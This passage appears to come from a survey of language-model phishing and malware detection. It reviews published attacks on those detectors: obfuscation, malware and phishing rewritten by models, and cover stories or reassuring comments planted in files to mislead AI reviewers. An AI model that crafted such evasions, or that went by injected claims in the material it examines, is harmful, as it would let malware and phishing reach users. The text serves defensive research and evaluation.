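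Mail servers already check some facts that can't be determined from an email's text. SPF is a public list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC checks that at least one of these matches the domain in the visible sender address, and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails. These checks take little computation and can stop a stranger from using a bank's exact address. Mail from a hacked account or a domain the attacker owns can still pass all of them.

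*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* found that prompts based on matching the sender's domain to the link's lost up to half their recall when the attacker used one domain for both. The models followed their instructions correctly, and in 98% of the explained failures their reasoning was consistent with the misleading match. The paper recommends looking up facts outside the email, such as the domain's age.

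### Cheaper classifiers

A small trained classifier can match or beat a general model when future mail resembles its training data, as BERT did in the test by Bista and colleagues. But it can also learn patterns that don't apply elsewhere. The classifier that flagged marketing emails relied partly on vocabulary from Enron, a company whose old emails are in many public collections, and that vocabulary is of little use at other companies.

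Cost estimates for language models vary widely. Malik and colleagues paid the equivalent of $32 per million emails for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but they gave it only a few fields from each email, and it flagged about 39% of the genuine ones. Abnormal AI's *Behavioral AI vs. General-Purpose LLMs* puts the cost of six leading models at 300 to 6,500 times that of the company's own product, or $6,000 to $130,000 per million emails. The models took 8 to 32 seconds per email, compared with 0.4 seconds for the product, and the best model caught only 54% of confirmed attacks. Abnormal AI sells the product that performed best, so the detection result needs an independent test.

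Malik and colleagues suggest using a cheap classifier for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain ones, but they did not test this arrangement. The costs support the idea. At the top of Abnormal AI's range, a verdict costs about 13 cents. That is expensive if a company checks every email it receives, but very little for a reported email that might otherwise take an analyst half an hour.

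## Attack tests: disguising malicious code without changing what it does

Most accuracy tests use unaltered malware. An attacker who expects a language model to read the code can alter it first, for example by obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does. In published tests, obfuscation mostly made language models flag more harmless code, but the models still caught about as much of what they were looking for. The highest evasion rates come from attacks on antivirus engines and small neural networks, so they are weak evidence of how easily language-model detectors can be evaded.

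### The program still has to work

An attacker can fool an image classifier by calculating how each pixel affects its score and adjusting many pixels slightly, and the result is still a picture. Malware is harder to disguise this way because changing a few arbitrary bytes may stop the program from running.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish between changing a detector's measurements of a program and changing the program itself. A detector turns a program z into a list of numbers, its feature vector x = φ(z). It flags the program if f(x), its score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", is above zero. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the numbers that makes f(x + δ) negative. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a series of edits T to the program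 that makes f(φ(T(z))) negative. Only the problem-space attack produces a file that someone could use in an attack.

An attacker can't simply work out which feature values would best evade the detector and convert them back into a program. Different programs can have the same feature vector, and some vectors match no working program. Also, if an attacker adds a piece of harmless code to change one feature, the rest of that code changes other features too.

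Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing a real attack has to specify: which edits the attacker can make, what the program must still do afterwards, how it will look plausible to a human inspector, and which clean-up steps it must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs. No general method can determine whether two programs do the same thing, so researchers have to test whether the edited program still works, because an evasion rate that includes broken programs overstates the threat.

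Attacks that meet these conditions are possible. The researchers used a collection of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 to automatically produce thousands of altered apps that evaded both the conventional classifier DREBIN and a version of it hardened against attack. Producing each altered app took a few minutes on average.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the detector and can use its internal values to calculate which changes would lower a file's malware score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit files and see the verdicts or scores. An attacker with no access has to alter the malware without being able to test the changes against the detector.

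Language-model detectors often fall between these cases. Anyone can download an open model, and many companies sell access to their closed models, so an attacker may be able to practise on the model a detector uses without knowing the detector's instructions or threshold.

Even a little feedback from a detector helps an attacker. *From Large Language Models to Adversarial Malware* (He, Yan and colleagues, presented in June 2025) tested a language model that chose edits to malware files based on scores from MalConv, a small neural network that reads raw bytes. Of 200 files, 43.5% evaded MalConv with a limit of one query, and 94% did with a limit of three. The researchers note that real antivirus products may block someone who sends too many queries.

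### Obfuscated code and false alarms

Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, tested three models on code that a compiler had obfuscated. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run, and it can rearrange the code along the way. They used four transformations:

- Control flow flattening breaks a function into pieces and puts them in a loop, where a variable determines which piece runs next.
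- Bogus control flow adds branches that never run.
- Instruction substitution replaces a simple operation with a longer equivalent.
- Basic block splitting cuts straight runs of code into smaller pieces joined by jumps.

The test used 40 functions written in C, 20 with a security vulnerability (a mistake that an attacker could exploit) and 20 without. None of them was malware, although the paper's subtitle refers to malware detection. The models had to decide which functions were vulnerable. The table shows how many of the 20 functions of each kind they flagged as vulnerable.

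| Model | Vulnerable, original | Vulnerable, obfuscated | Safe, original | Safe, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 16 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 18 | 8 | 14 |

After obfuscation, false alarms across the three models doubled from 21 to 42, while the number of vulnerable functions caught rose slightly, from 46 to 50. Böke and Torka's figures therefore contradict their conclusion that obfuscation makes models more likely to call vulnerable code safe.

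The test is small, so the smaller changes in the results could be partly due to chance. The paper gives one result per model for all four transformations together, so it doesn't show which had the largest effect. The researchers also gave the models each function's C source before the compiled version, but defenders rarely have the source code of real malware.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence because it tests detectors on both malicious and harmless Python packages after obfuscation. A tool renamed variables, flattened control flow and encoded text in 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages. The false positive rates below are calculated from the number of false alarms. The detector SocketAI combines two language models, here GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, while GuardDog uses fixed rules.

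| Detector | Recall, original | Recall, obfuscated | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 98% | 99% | 5% | 63% |
| SocketAI | 88% | 87% | 7% | 19% |
| GuardDog | 94% | 81% | 6% | 2% |

GuardDog missed some malware once it was obfuscated, as expected of a tool that uses fixed rules. GPT-4.1 still caught nearly all the obfuscated malware, but it also flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless packages. At that rate, if 1% of obfuscated packages were malicious, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. SocketAI's false positive rate also rose, but much less, so the effect depends on how the detector uses the model.

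*AttackonCTF* (2026) found a similar problem when models looked for bugs in hardware designs. In one test, full obfuscation reduced the share of bugs found from 83% to 54%, but accuracy fell further, from 67% to 16%, because the models reported more bugs that weren't there.

These false alarms matter more if honest developers often obfuscate their code, and in Android apps they routinely do. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) notes that R8, the default optimisation tool in Android Studio, relies heavily on renaming, which is also the kind of obfuscation that models recognise best. A detector that treats renaming as a sign of malware would flag many ordinary apps.

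### Why obfuscation confuses a model

A flattened function does the same thing as the original when it runs, but a language model reads it as text. In ordinary source code, related steps are usually near each other, the layout shows which steps depend on a condition, and a name such as "isAdmin" hints at what a value is for. Flattening removes most of this structure. To follow the program, the model has to track the variable that selects the next piece, often over many steps, and one mistake can make it misread the order of the rest.

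Instruction substitution replaces a common operation with a sequence of instructions that is rare or absent in the model's training data. Bogus branches add code unrelated to what the program does, and the model has to detect that this code never runs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, tested 19 obfuscation techniques on 15 models, again using vulnerable code rather than malware. Detection suffered most from virtualization, which replaces the program's instructions with a made-up set and adds an interpreter to run them, and from mixing programming languages. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were the least stable, and increasing size beyond that brought diminishing returns. Reasoning models did better on the original code, but their performance dropped more when it was obfuscated.

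Some changes improved detection. Li and colleagues attribute this to the changes removing misleading clues, such as a reassuring name on an unsafe function. So a test with only one kind of obfuscation can't show how a detector will handle other kinds.

### Malware rewritten by language models

Obfuscated code often looks strange, which may be why models flag so much of it. Instead of obfuscating malware, an attacker could have a language model rewrite it as different code that looks normal.

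*LLMalMorph* (2025) tested whether a language model could disguise ten pieces of Windows malware with available source code. The researchers had Codestral, an open model with 22 billion parameters, rewrite functions in six ways, for example to make them more efficient or to obfuscate them. A person fixed compilation errors, which took an average of 1.3 minutes per version. Of the 618 resulting variants, 449 (73%) set off fewer antivirus engines on VirusTotal than the original malware did.

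The researchers ran these less-detected variants in a sandbox to check whether they still worked, and compared the system functions each variant called with those the original called. They counted a variant as working if it kept at least 96% of the original's sequence of calls in order. The table covers seven of the ten samples.

| Malware | Engines that flagged the original | Engines that flagged the variants, on average | Less-detected variants that still worked |
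|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Babuk | 72% | 70% | 30% |
| Conti | 65% | 64% | 20% |

Rewriting clearly lowered detection for some samples, but on average two in five engines still flagged even the Exeinfector variants. For Fungus, Babuk and Conti, most of the variants with lower detection rates no longer behaved like the original.

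The paper also reports success rates of up to 91% against MalGraph, a machine-learning classifier. The 91% was for one rewriting method applied to Babuk, and it doesn't take into account whether the variants still worked. Of the 24 combinations of malware and rewriting method, 15 had a success rate of zero. The researchers also tried two other classifiers, but neither detected any of the ten original samples with the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate.

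Rewriting code for efficiency lowered detection more consistently than obfuscation did. On Hybrid Analysis, another scanning service, obfuscation raised the share of engines that flagged Exeinfector from 27% to 41%. The researchers suggest that this may have happened because the model added a well-known technique for resisting analysis.

In *SecRL-Prune* (2026), two language models each rewrote one function in a piece of Python malware. On VirusTotal, 28 of 63 engines flagged the original, while 12 flagged one model's version and 9 flagged the other's. This is a single sample, but it suggests that many engines were matching specific patterns in the code.

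In the attack by He and colleagues, the model chose from seven fixed edits to the compiled file, such as adding bytes in places that don't affect how the program runs, and didn't write or rewrite any code. Using Qwen 1.5 32B, the attack got 98.6% of 2,036 malware files past MalConv. All the altered files still ran in a sandbox, but that doesn't prove they still did the same things.

The researchers then submitted 500 of the files that had evaded MalConv to VirusTotal and looked at the results from 12 antivirus products that use machine learning on static features. On average, the products missed 89.9% of the files, and even the best missed 80%. Choosing only files that had evaded MalConv probably made little difference, since nearly all the edited files had. More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many of the original files the 12 products caught, so readers can't tell how much of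 the 89.9% was due to the edits.

Neither LLMalMorph nor He and colleagues attacked a language-model detector, and neither counted false alarms on harmless software. He and colleagues' edits don't change the program's instructions, so a language model that reads decompiled code would receive much the same code as before. Rewriting the source code is a more serious concern because it changes the code such a model reads without making that code look unusual.

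### Judging code by what it does

One defence is to run a program in a sandbox and judge it by its behaviour. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, notes that this handles obfuscation better than static analysis but requires more resources.

*Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack that disguises malware's behaviour by altering the sequence of system functions it calls. The attack evaded behavioural detectors up to 99% of the time, and the altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. The detectors were machine-learning models that classify programs by these sequences, so the result may not apply to a language model that reads a full sandbox report. The evasion rate also doesn't measure how often the detectors flag harmless programs.

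A detector can also describe what code does without running it. PyGuard, built by Guo and colleagues, has a language model undo the obfuscation and translate the code around each sensitive function call into a sequence of standard actions, such as "create socket" or "send http post". PyGuard then compares the sequence with 304 patterns from known packages. A match with a pattern that occurred only in malicious code or only in benign code decides the verdict. In unclear cases, the model compares the code with similar examples of both kinds.

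PyGuard, using GPT-4.1, wrongly flagged 25 of the 1,019 obfuscated benign packages, compared with 637 for GPT-4.1 alone, and missed 10 malicious packages instead of 13. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it raised 36 false alarms, so PyGuard's patterns mattered more than the size of the model.

The test may overstate how well PyGuard works, though, because the patterns and the test packages came from the same collection. Attackers often release the same code in many packages, and 8,543 malicious packages in the collection contained only 2,283 distinct malicious snippets. Some test packages may therefore have been near copies of ones used to find the patterns. The researchers also used only one obfuscation tool.

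### Cleaning up the code first

Another defence is deobfuscation, which tries to make disguised code readable again before the detector classifies it. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) lists several tools for this. PowerPeeler follows a PowerShell script as it runs, while SAFE-Deobs simplifies JavaScript by calculating fixed values in advance and removing code that never runs.

Language models can also deobfuscate code, but not reliably. In *JsDeObsBench* (2025), their average score for simplifying obfuscated JavaScript malware was 28.85% higher than that of older tools, but they often changed what the code did, so a detector would be judging a different program. GPT-4o refused many of the requests because its safety filter reacted to the malicious code. The benchmark scores the deobfuscated code, not a detector's verdicts on it, so it doesn't show whether deobfuscation would reduce false alarms on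 legitimate software.

A simpler approach is to remove details that an attacker can easily change. The detector in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) replaces every function and variable name in decompiled code with a numbered placeholder and deletes all comments, in both malicious and benign files. Renaming then has almost no effect, but the model also loses any names that accurately describe the code, and the placeholders don't counter flattened control flow. The full system caught 93.5% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.45%, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the placeholders.

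### Training on disguised malware

Developers can also add altered malware to a detector's training data, as Montaruli and colleagues did with their conventional classifier for Python packages. Their attack tried different combinations of edits, such as encoding text and renaming functions, and used the classifier's score to find the most effective ones. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the attack cut recall from 95% to 24%. When the researchers retrained the classifier and attacked it again, recall was 87%. Recall on unaltered malware stayed at about 95%.

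The researchers altered only the malicious packages, so this test doesn't measure the false positive rate for obfuscated benign ones. They also counted false alarms on 122,398 real PyPI releases, and the classifiers with and without the extra training each raised 1,210. Those false alarms would include any on obfuscated benign packages, but the researchers don't report these separately.

The benefit on real packages was also much smaller. The retrained classifier found 246 malicious packages and the original found 242. The difference was probably small because most real attackers used little obfuscation. Of the 254 malicious packages that at least one of the two classifiers found, 66 (26%) contained obfuscation of the kinds tested. Adding the top-scoring 20% of the altered malicious packages to the training data gave the best result, while adding all of them cut recall on the real releases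 from 68% to 41%.

The attack on the retrained classifier used the same kinds of edits as the training data, so the 87% doesn't measure how well the classifier would resist a new kind of disguise. Rullo cites research in which such training sometimes helped but did not consistently protect detectors against other attacks.

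## Attack tests: rewording phishing messages and altering phishing pages

A phishing message is much easier to disguise than a program. A careless edit can stop code from running, but an attacker can word the same request in many ways, and a chatbot can write a new version in seconds. In published tests, rewording sharply reduced the accuracy of some detectors, barely changed it for others and improved it for a few. Most of these detectors are small trained classifiers or spam filters, so the results are weaker evidence about large general models.

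Like altered malware, an altered phishing message still has to work, which means getting the recipient to click a link, enter a password or make a payment. Researchers can run altered malware in a sandbox, but they can only find out whether an email works by trying it on people. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reviewed 56 studies of model-written phishing and found that most check only whether messages look plausible, while few measure clicks, disclosed passwords or payments. An evasion rate for emails may therefore include messages that wouldn't fool anyone.

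### Ten detectors on human-written and model-written messages

Chen and colleagues also tested five academic and five industrial detectors as released, without retraining. They measured performance by MCC, where 0 is no better than guessing. The table covers seven of the ten detectors. Its last two columns come from a separate comparison of two ways of rewording the same phishing messages.

| Detector | Human-written | Model-written | Synonyms swapped | Freely rewritten |
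|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| SpamScanner | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| PiMRef | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on model-written material, but the size of the drop varied. PiMRef's score fell by less than 0.01 and Rspamd's by 0.02, and neither had performed well on human-written messages. The large drops were in detectors that had worked reasonably well on those messages, such as SecureNet, the best of the ten.

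Chen and colleagues caution that even these drops may not be due to whether a human or a model wrote the messages. The human-written and model-written messages came from different public datasets, which can differ in many other ways, including labelling accuracy.

### The same messages, reworded

The researchers compared three rewritten versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages to separate the effect of rewording from differences between datasets. One procedure mainly replaced words with synonyms, another followed fixed rewriting rules, and the third let a language model rewrite freely as long as it kept names and similar details consistent. The choice of procedure significantly changed which messages the detectors caught.

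ScamLLM's MCC was 0.57 on messages reworded with synonyms and 0.01, about chance level, on freely rewritten ones. This is the most dramatic result in the benchmark, but ScamLLM may not be a fair example, because Chen and colleagues' own survey classifies the work behind it as a defence that screens the prompts people give to chatbots, not finished emails. SecureNet's fall from 0.74 to 0.46 is probably a better guide to how free rewriting affects a decent email classifier.

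SpamAssassin, a long-established spam filter, scored 0.42 on freely rewritten messages and 0.23 on messages reworded with synonyms. Three other detectors also did slightly better on the freely rewritten messages. An attacker who can't practise on the target's detector therefore can't be sure which kind of rewording will help.

Detection also depends on which language model wrote the phishing. Chen and colleagues varied the model but kept the prompts and procedure the same. SecureNet's MCC was 0.64 on Llama's messages and 0.20 on DeepSeek's, so a test with phishing from one model is a poor guide to phishing from another. SecureNet caught 7.4% of DeepSeek's messages, while a detector built with XGBoost caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's MCC on the DeepSeek set was also 0.20, which suggests that it flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

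### What the missed messages had in common

Chen and colleagues used a trained model to score messages for six principles of persuasion (authority, scarcity, liking, reciprocity, social proof and commitment), then looked at the principles in pairs. Among human-written messages, all 21 pairs scored higher in phishing than in benign messages. Among model-written messages, only two pairs did, by very small margins, and 12 scored slightly higher in the benign messages.

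Phishing scored as more persuasive when a model wrote it, but most of the scores rose even more when a model wrote the benign messages. A warm and persuasive tone will therefore be a poor warning sign at a company whose staff and suppliers write their emails with chatbots.

The researchers also compared the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3, the best industrial detector, caught with those they missed. The missed messages were about 15 percentage points less likely to express explicit urgency, 36 to 38 points less likely to mention logging in or an account, and 32 to 39 points less likely to ask the reader to submit information. Direct instructions to visit a page were about equally common in both groups.

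Yet the messages SecureNet missed scored higher on scarcity, the principle behind limited offers and deadlines. The rewriting seems to have kept the pressure on the reader while dropping the stock phrases that usually express it. This is a correlation, and it doesn't hold for every kind of persuasion. High liking scores were more common in the messages SecureNet missed, but also in those XGBoost and Rspamd caught.

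### Misspellings and text clean-up

A cruder way to alter a message is to misspell some of its words. A person can still read "acc0unt", but a classifier that relies on known words may not recognise it. The obvious defence is to correct the spelling before classifying the message.

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested this defence on five conventional classifiers, none of them a large language model. The clean-up corrected spelling and split run-together words. Four attack programs, with full access to the classifier they targeted, added, dropped, swapped or replaced characters in 498 phishing emails.

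The best classifier was a small neural network, which caught 87% of these emails before any attack. An attack called DeepWordBug cut this to 5%, and the clean-up brought it back to about 78%. TextBugger, which altered more than half the words in an average email, also cut it to 5%, but the clean-up brought it back to only about 57%. The version of the network whose clean-up included spelling correction and word splitting recovered 89% of the emails that had evaded it through DeepWordBug, compared with 18% for a version with only standard text preparation.

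These figures probably overstate the protection. The attack programs altered each email to evade the classifier, and the clean-up ran only afterwards, so the alterations were not designed to survive it. An attacker who knew about the spelling corrector could use correctly spelled synonyms, which it would not change. Clean-up also removes a clue, since a message full of look-alike characters is suspicious in itself.

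The extra clean-up used as a defence also made Kulal and colleagues' best network worse overall on later emails that nobody had attacked, although they write that it consistently improved results. The network's recall rose from 90% to 93%, but its false positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose from 3.6% to 5.5%. In the paper's tables, the results for a random forest classifier are identical under two different attacks, down to the average number of queries, so one set was probably copied from the other by mistake.

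### Altering a phishing page

An attacker can change more in a phishing page than in an email, because the page's code and appearance can vary separately. *PhishLang*, a 2024 paper on a phishing detector, concentrates on source code changes that preserve the layout, because altering the appearance often leaves visible flaws that make visitors suspicious. An attacker can also put hidden padding text in an email or page, a trick known from real emails.

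Changing a phishing page's code doesn't help attackers much against a detector that looks at the page as a visitor would. *KnowPhish* (2024) describes a detector that normally reads a page's code. For pages that replaced their text with images, the researchers switched to GPT-4V, which could read the screenshot instead.

Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *From ML to LLM*, tested several kinds of page detector on the same type of attack. Their software turned genuine pages into phishing pages by making randomly chosen changes to the code and appearance, such as fading, blurring or rotating logos. It also gave each page a web address resembling the real one. The language-model detector used Gemini 1.5 Flash to name the brand and then decide whether the address belonged to it.

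| Detector | What it examines | Recall on ordinary phishing pages | Recall on altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack model | Address and code | 98% | 71% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshot | 88% | 73% |
| Phishpedia | Logo in the screenshot | 82% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Code and address | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Screenshot and address | 97% | 80% |

Gemini, working from screenshots, caught more of the altered pages than either of the older image-based detectors, and it raised no false alarms on 82 genuine pages. With so few pages, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 4%. Phishpedia's result is hard to interpret because the retrained version also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the same genuine pages. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their smaller training set may have contributed to its poor performance.

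The two recall columns also come from different sets of pages. The ordinary phishing pages came from PhishTank, a public collection, while the altered ones started as genuine pages. The drops in recall therefore reflect other differences between the sets as well as the alterations, as in the ten-detector benchmark.

In one reported case, Gemini correctly identified the brand on a fake page as Yahoo despite the page's altered appearance, but then accepted an address that merely contained Yahoo's name as one of the company's own. A list of Yahoo's real domains would have caught this page.

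Unlike most email tests, this study also tested its attacks on people. Participants judging the pages by appearance thought about 48% of them were genuine, so many of the altered pages were still convincing.

The researchers then put eight altered pages online and tracked them for nine days on VirusTotal, which had 96 security vendors at the time. On the first day, one vendor flagged one page. By the third day, 18 vendors had flagged the fake Microsoft page and 16 the fake Yahoo page, and the counts changed little after that. The delay could have exposed early visitors, but the alterations may not have caused it. The study had no unaltered phishing pages for comparison, and any new phishing page may take a day or two to appear on blocklists.

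### Phishing pages written from scratch by language models

An attacker can also have a language model write a new phishing page instead of altering an existing one. *PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared pages written by 14 models with 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals had used in real attacks. All of them imitated Amazon, PayPal, Facebook or Wells Fargo.

The model-written pages reproduced the brand's name 84% of the time but its logo only 18% of the time, compared with 91% and 42% for the kits. Detectors that match logos are therefore less useful here, because most of these pages have no recognisable logo. A language model that reads the text would probably still be able to name the brand, but the study didn't test such a detector.

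The missing logos may also make the pages less effective. People comparing them with the real sites rated their similarity at 2.0 out of 5 on average, and only 39% of the pages that displayed properly could capture and store a password. The best models did much better, with GPT-4.1's pages working 86 to 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the kits. Ji and colleagues also found recurring patterns in the models' code, such as copying button styles but not form fonts. Existing similarity-based detectors miss these patterns, but new ones could use them.

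### Has good grammar made phishing undetectable?

Before chatbots, bad spelling and clumsy sentences gave many phishing emails away. Kulal and colleagues argue that fluent emails written by language models are increasingly hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. That is plausible for people who rely on spotting mistakes, but their results don't show that software can't detect such emails.

They tested their classifiers on 88 phishing emails written by GPT-4o and Llama 3. Of the 30 combinations of classifier and text preparation, 26 caught at least three-quarters of the emails, and two caught all of them. However, the test included no legitimate emails. The classifiers had learned what legitimate mail looks like from Enron messages sent between 1997 and 2001, so they might flag almost any modern email. The results are therefore little evidence that the classifiers would be usable, though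 they are good evidence that phishing emails written by language models are not "undetectable".

Large general models vary even more. On one phishing set in *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1% of the items, Grok 3 missed 49%, GPT-5 missed 72% and GPT-4o missed 99.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result suggests that the items can be detected, but they were all phishing, so the test didn't measure false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro often raised false alarms on sandbox reports and packages.

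Defenders can also reply that rewording leaves the most important evidence unchanged: the link still leads to the attacker's site, the sender still isn't the bank, and the message still has to get the recipient to do something. This is a good argument for links and senders, because ordinary software can check them without relying on the wording. The ten-detector benchmark couldn't measure the benefit of such checks well, because it focused on text and lacked some of the signals a real mail system has.

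Checking links and senders gives only partial protection, since an attacker may own the domain or write from a hacked account. A QR code can also keep the address out of the text, and Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded to QR codes about as often as to ordinary links.

The requested action is harder to use as evidence. Rewording has to keep the request in some form, but the messages that got past SecureNet and PhishingV3 contained far fewer explicit requests to log in or submit information. A detector would have to infer the request from context. A large language model should be better at this than a filter that looks for set phrases, but the benchmark didn't compare them on this. In a longer conversation, the first message may not contain the request at all.

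Genuine senders make the same requests as phishers, so correctly identifying the request isn't enough to tell whether a message is phishing. But it does provide something to check outside the message, such as whether the supplier has really changed its bank account.

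## Attack tests: text in the file or message that is aimed at the model

An attacker can leave malicious material undisguised and add text meant for the model. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the attacker's material as one stream of text. The added text can tell the model to give a benign verdict, or it can give an innocent explanation for whatever looks suspicious. The attacker can also add enough harmless material to push the malicious part out of the model's input or make it easy to overlook, which doesn't require persuading the model of anything.

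In published tests, direct instructions to the model were usually the least effective attack. Cover stories led several models to wrong verdicts, and very large files often escaped detection even without any text aimed at the model.

### Orders and cover stories in malware

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, compared direct instructions with a cover story on the same malware. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a summary of each of 50 malicious Windows programs, covering its headers, imported functions and readable text but not its code. The model rated 35 of the 50 as malicious. The researchers then added text to these 35 programs, without changing what the programs do, and asked the model for new verdicts.

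Direct instructions changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign, but a cover story changed 30 of them. The researchers also gave the files with the cover story to two other models.

| Model | Benign | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Gemini still received the list of suspicious functions along with the cover story, but judged them normal for the kind of program the story described. Claude often treated the story itself as a warning sign, reasoning that genuine products rarely contain text meant to convince analysts that they are legitimate.

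GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a benign verdict, but they rated 71% and 43% of the programs, respectively, as less than malicious. These lower ratings can still help an attacker, because analysts who start with the worst verdicts will reach those files later. GPT-5.5 Pro's stated confidence in the malicious verdicts it kept also fell by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 71% and 43% may overstate the effect, though, because Choi and colleagues count downgrades from Gemini's original verdicts, not from each model's own. Their confidence data include nine programs that GPT rated suspicious both with and without the cover story, so up to nine of its 25 apparent downgrades may not be downgrades.

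A story worked better when it explained what the program could do. A vague claim of academic use turned 40% of Gemini's verdicts benign, while a story that accounted for the suspicious functions turned 83% benign. On 40 malicious Linux programs, whose features matched the story less well, Gemini gave 16 benign verdicts. GPT and Claude again gave none. GPT rated only one of the programs as less than malicious, and Claude only three.

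A different paper, also called *ALIBI* (2026), found a similar effect in models that look for security vulnerabilities. Comments tailored to the code consistently led the models to drop correct reports. In one case, several model roles debated a possible flaw. The role defending the code cited a comment that ruled the flaw out, and the role making the final decision accepted this.

The malware test was small, with one verdict per file. Newer versions of all three models were available by the time the paper appeared in September 2026. Choi and colleagues left the executable code unchanged but didn't run the altered programs to confirm that they still worked. A detector that also reads decompiled code or a sandbox report would have more evidence against the story.

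Windows Defender, a conventional detector, detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs but missed 10 of those 39 after the researchers made the same change to them. Defender doesn't interpret the story, so the added material probably changed the file features it relies on.

### A warning in the prompt

Developers can tell the model not to trust what it reads. Choi and colleagues tested a prompt warning Gemini 2.5 Pro that an attacker controls a file's text and metadata, and that any claims they make about the file need checking. The prompt didn't mention cover stories. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of the 35 programs (83%) to 15 (43%), and verdicts less severe than malicious fell from 31 to 22. No program's verdict changed to benign.

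The warning clearly helped, but Gemini still cleared more than two in five of the malicious programs. The researchers tested no benign files, so the warning's effect on false alarms is unknown. It could cause many, because legitimate security software contains text about its own purpose and uses many of the same system functions as malware. A model that gives less weight to such explanations might start flagging this software.

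### Reassuring comments in scripts

Cloudflare runs small customer-written programs, called Workers, on its network. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes Workers that its researchers found in March 2026, with thousands of lines of comments telling AI reviewers, in many languages, that the code was legitimate. The scripts were for VPN and proxy services. The comments mostly made crude claims about the code rather than giving the reviewers direct instructions.

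The researchers then inserted similar comments at random points in 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were phishing scripts, and another third were for proxies and tunnels. Seven models, which Cloudflare doesn't name, judged versions with 0 to 1,000 comments in 18,400 calls.

On average, the models detected 67% of the unaltered scripts. They detected 53% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, 77% when they made up 1 to 10%, and 98 to 99% when they made up more than 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can influence a model unnoticed, but a large number exposes the attacker.

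That is only part of the explanation, because twenty comments make up a much larger share of a small script than of a 3 MB one, and the models were already much better at detecting small scripts.

| File size | Scripts | Detected with no comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94% | 99% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 71% | 64% |
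| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70% | 73% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 18% | 12% |

Within each size group, adding 20 comments changed the detection rate by at most about seven percentage points, and the largest change was in a group of only three scripts. Averaged over the seven models and all sizes, the detection rate was 68% with no comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000. The fall from 67% to 53% therefore seems to come mostly from the large files in the low-comment group, not from the comments.

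Another problem with the pooled figures is that Cloudflare counts 789 verdicts on unaltered scripts, but seven models judging 100 scripts once each could give at most 700. Cloudflare may have included an eighth model that is missing from its other tables.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the unaltered scripts but only 67% with 20 comments. Another cheap model's detection rate rose from 65% to 75% with 20 comments and to 91% with 1,000, apparently because it treated the repeated reassurance as a sign of fraud. The three most advanced models detected at least as many scripts with 20 comments as with none. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, so a security team can't look up which result applies to the one it uses.

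The language of the comments affected detection for some models. With 1,000 comments, one cheap model detected 68% of the scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian. One of the advanced models detected 76% with English comments and 83% with each of the other four languages tested: Estonian, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. But averaged across all seven models, detection ranged only from 73% for Estonian to 78% for Russian.

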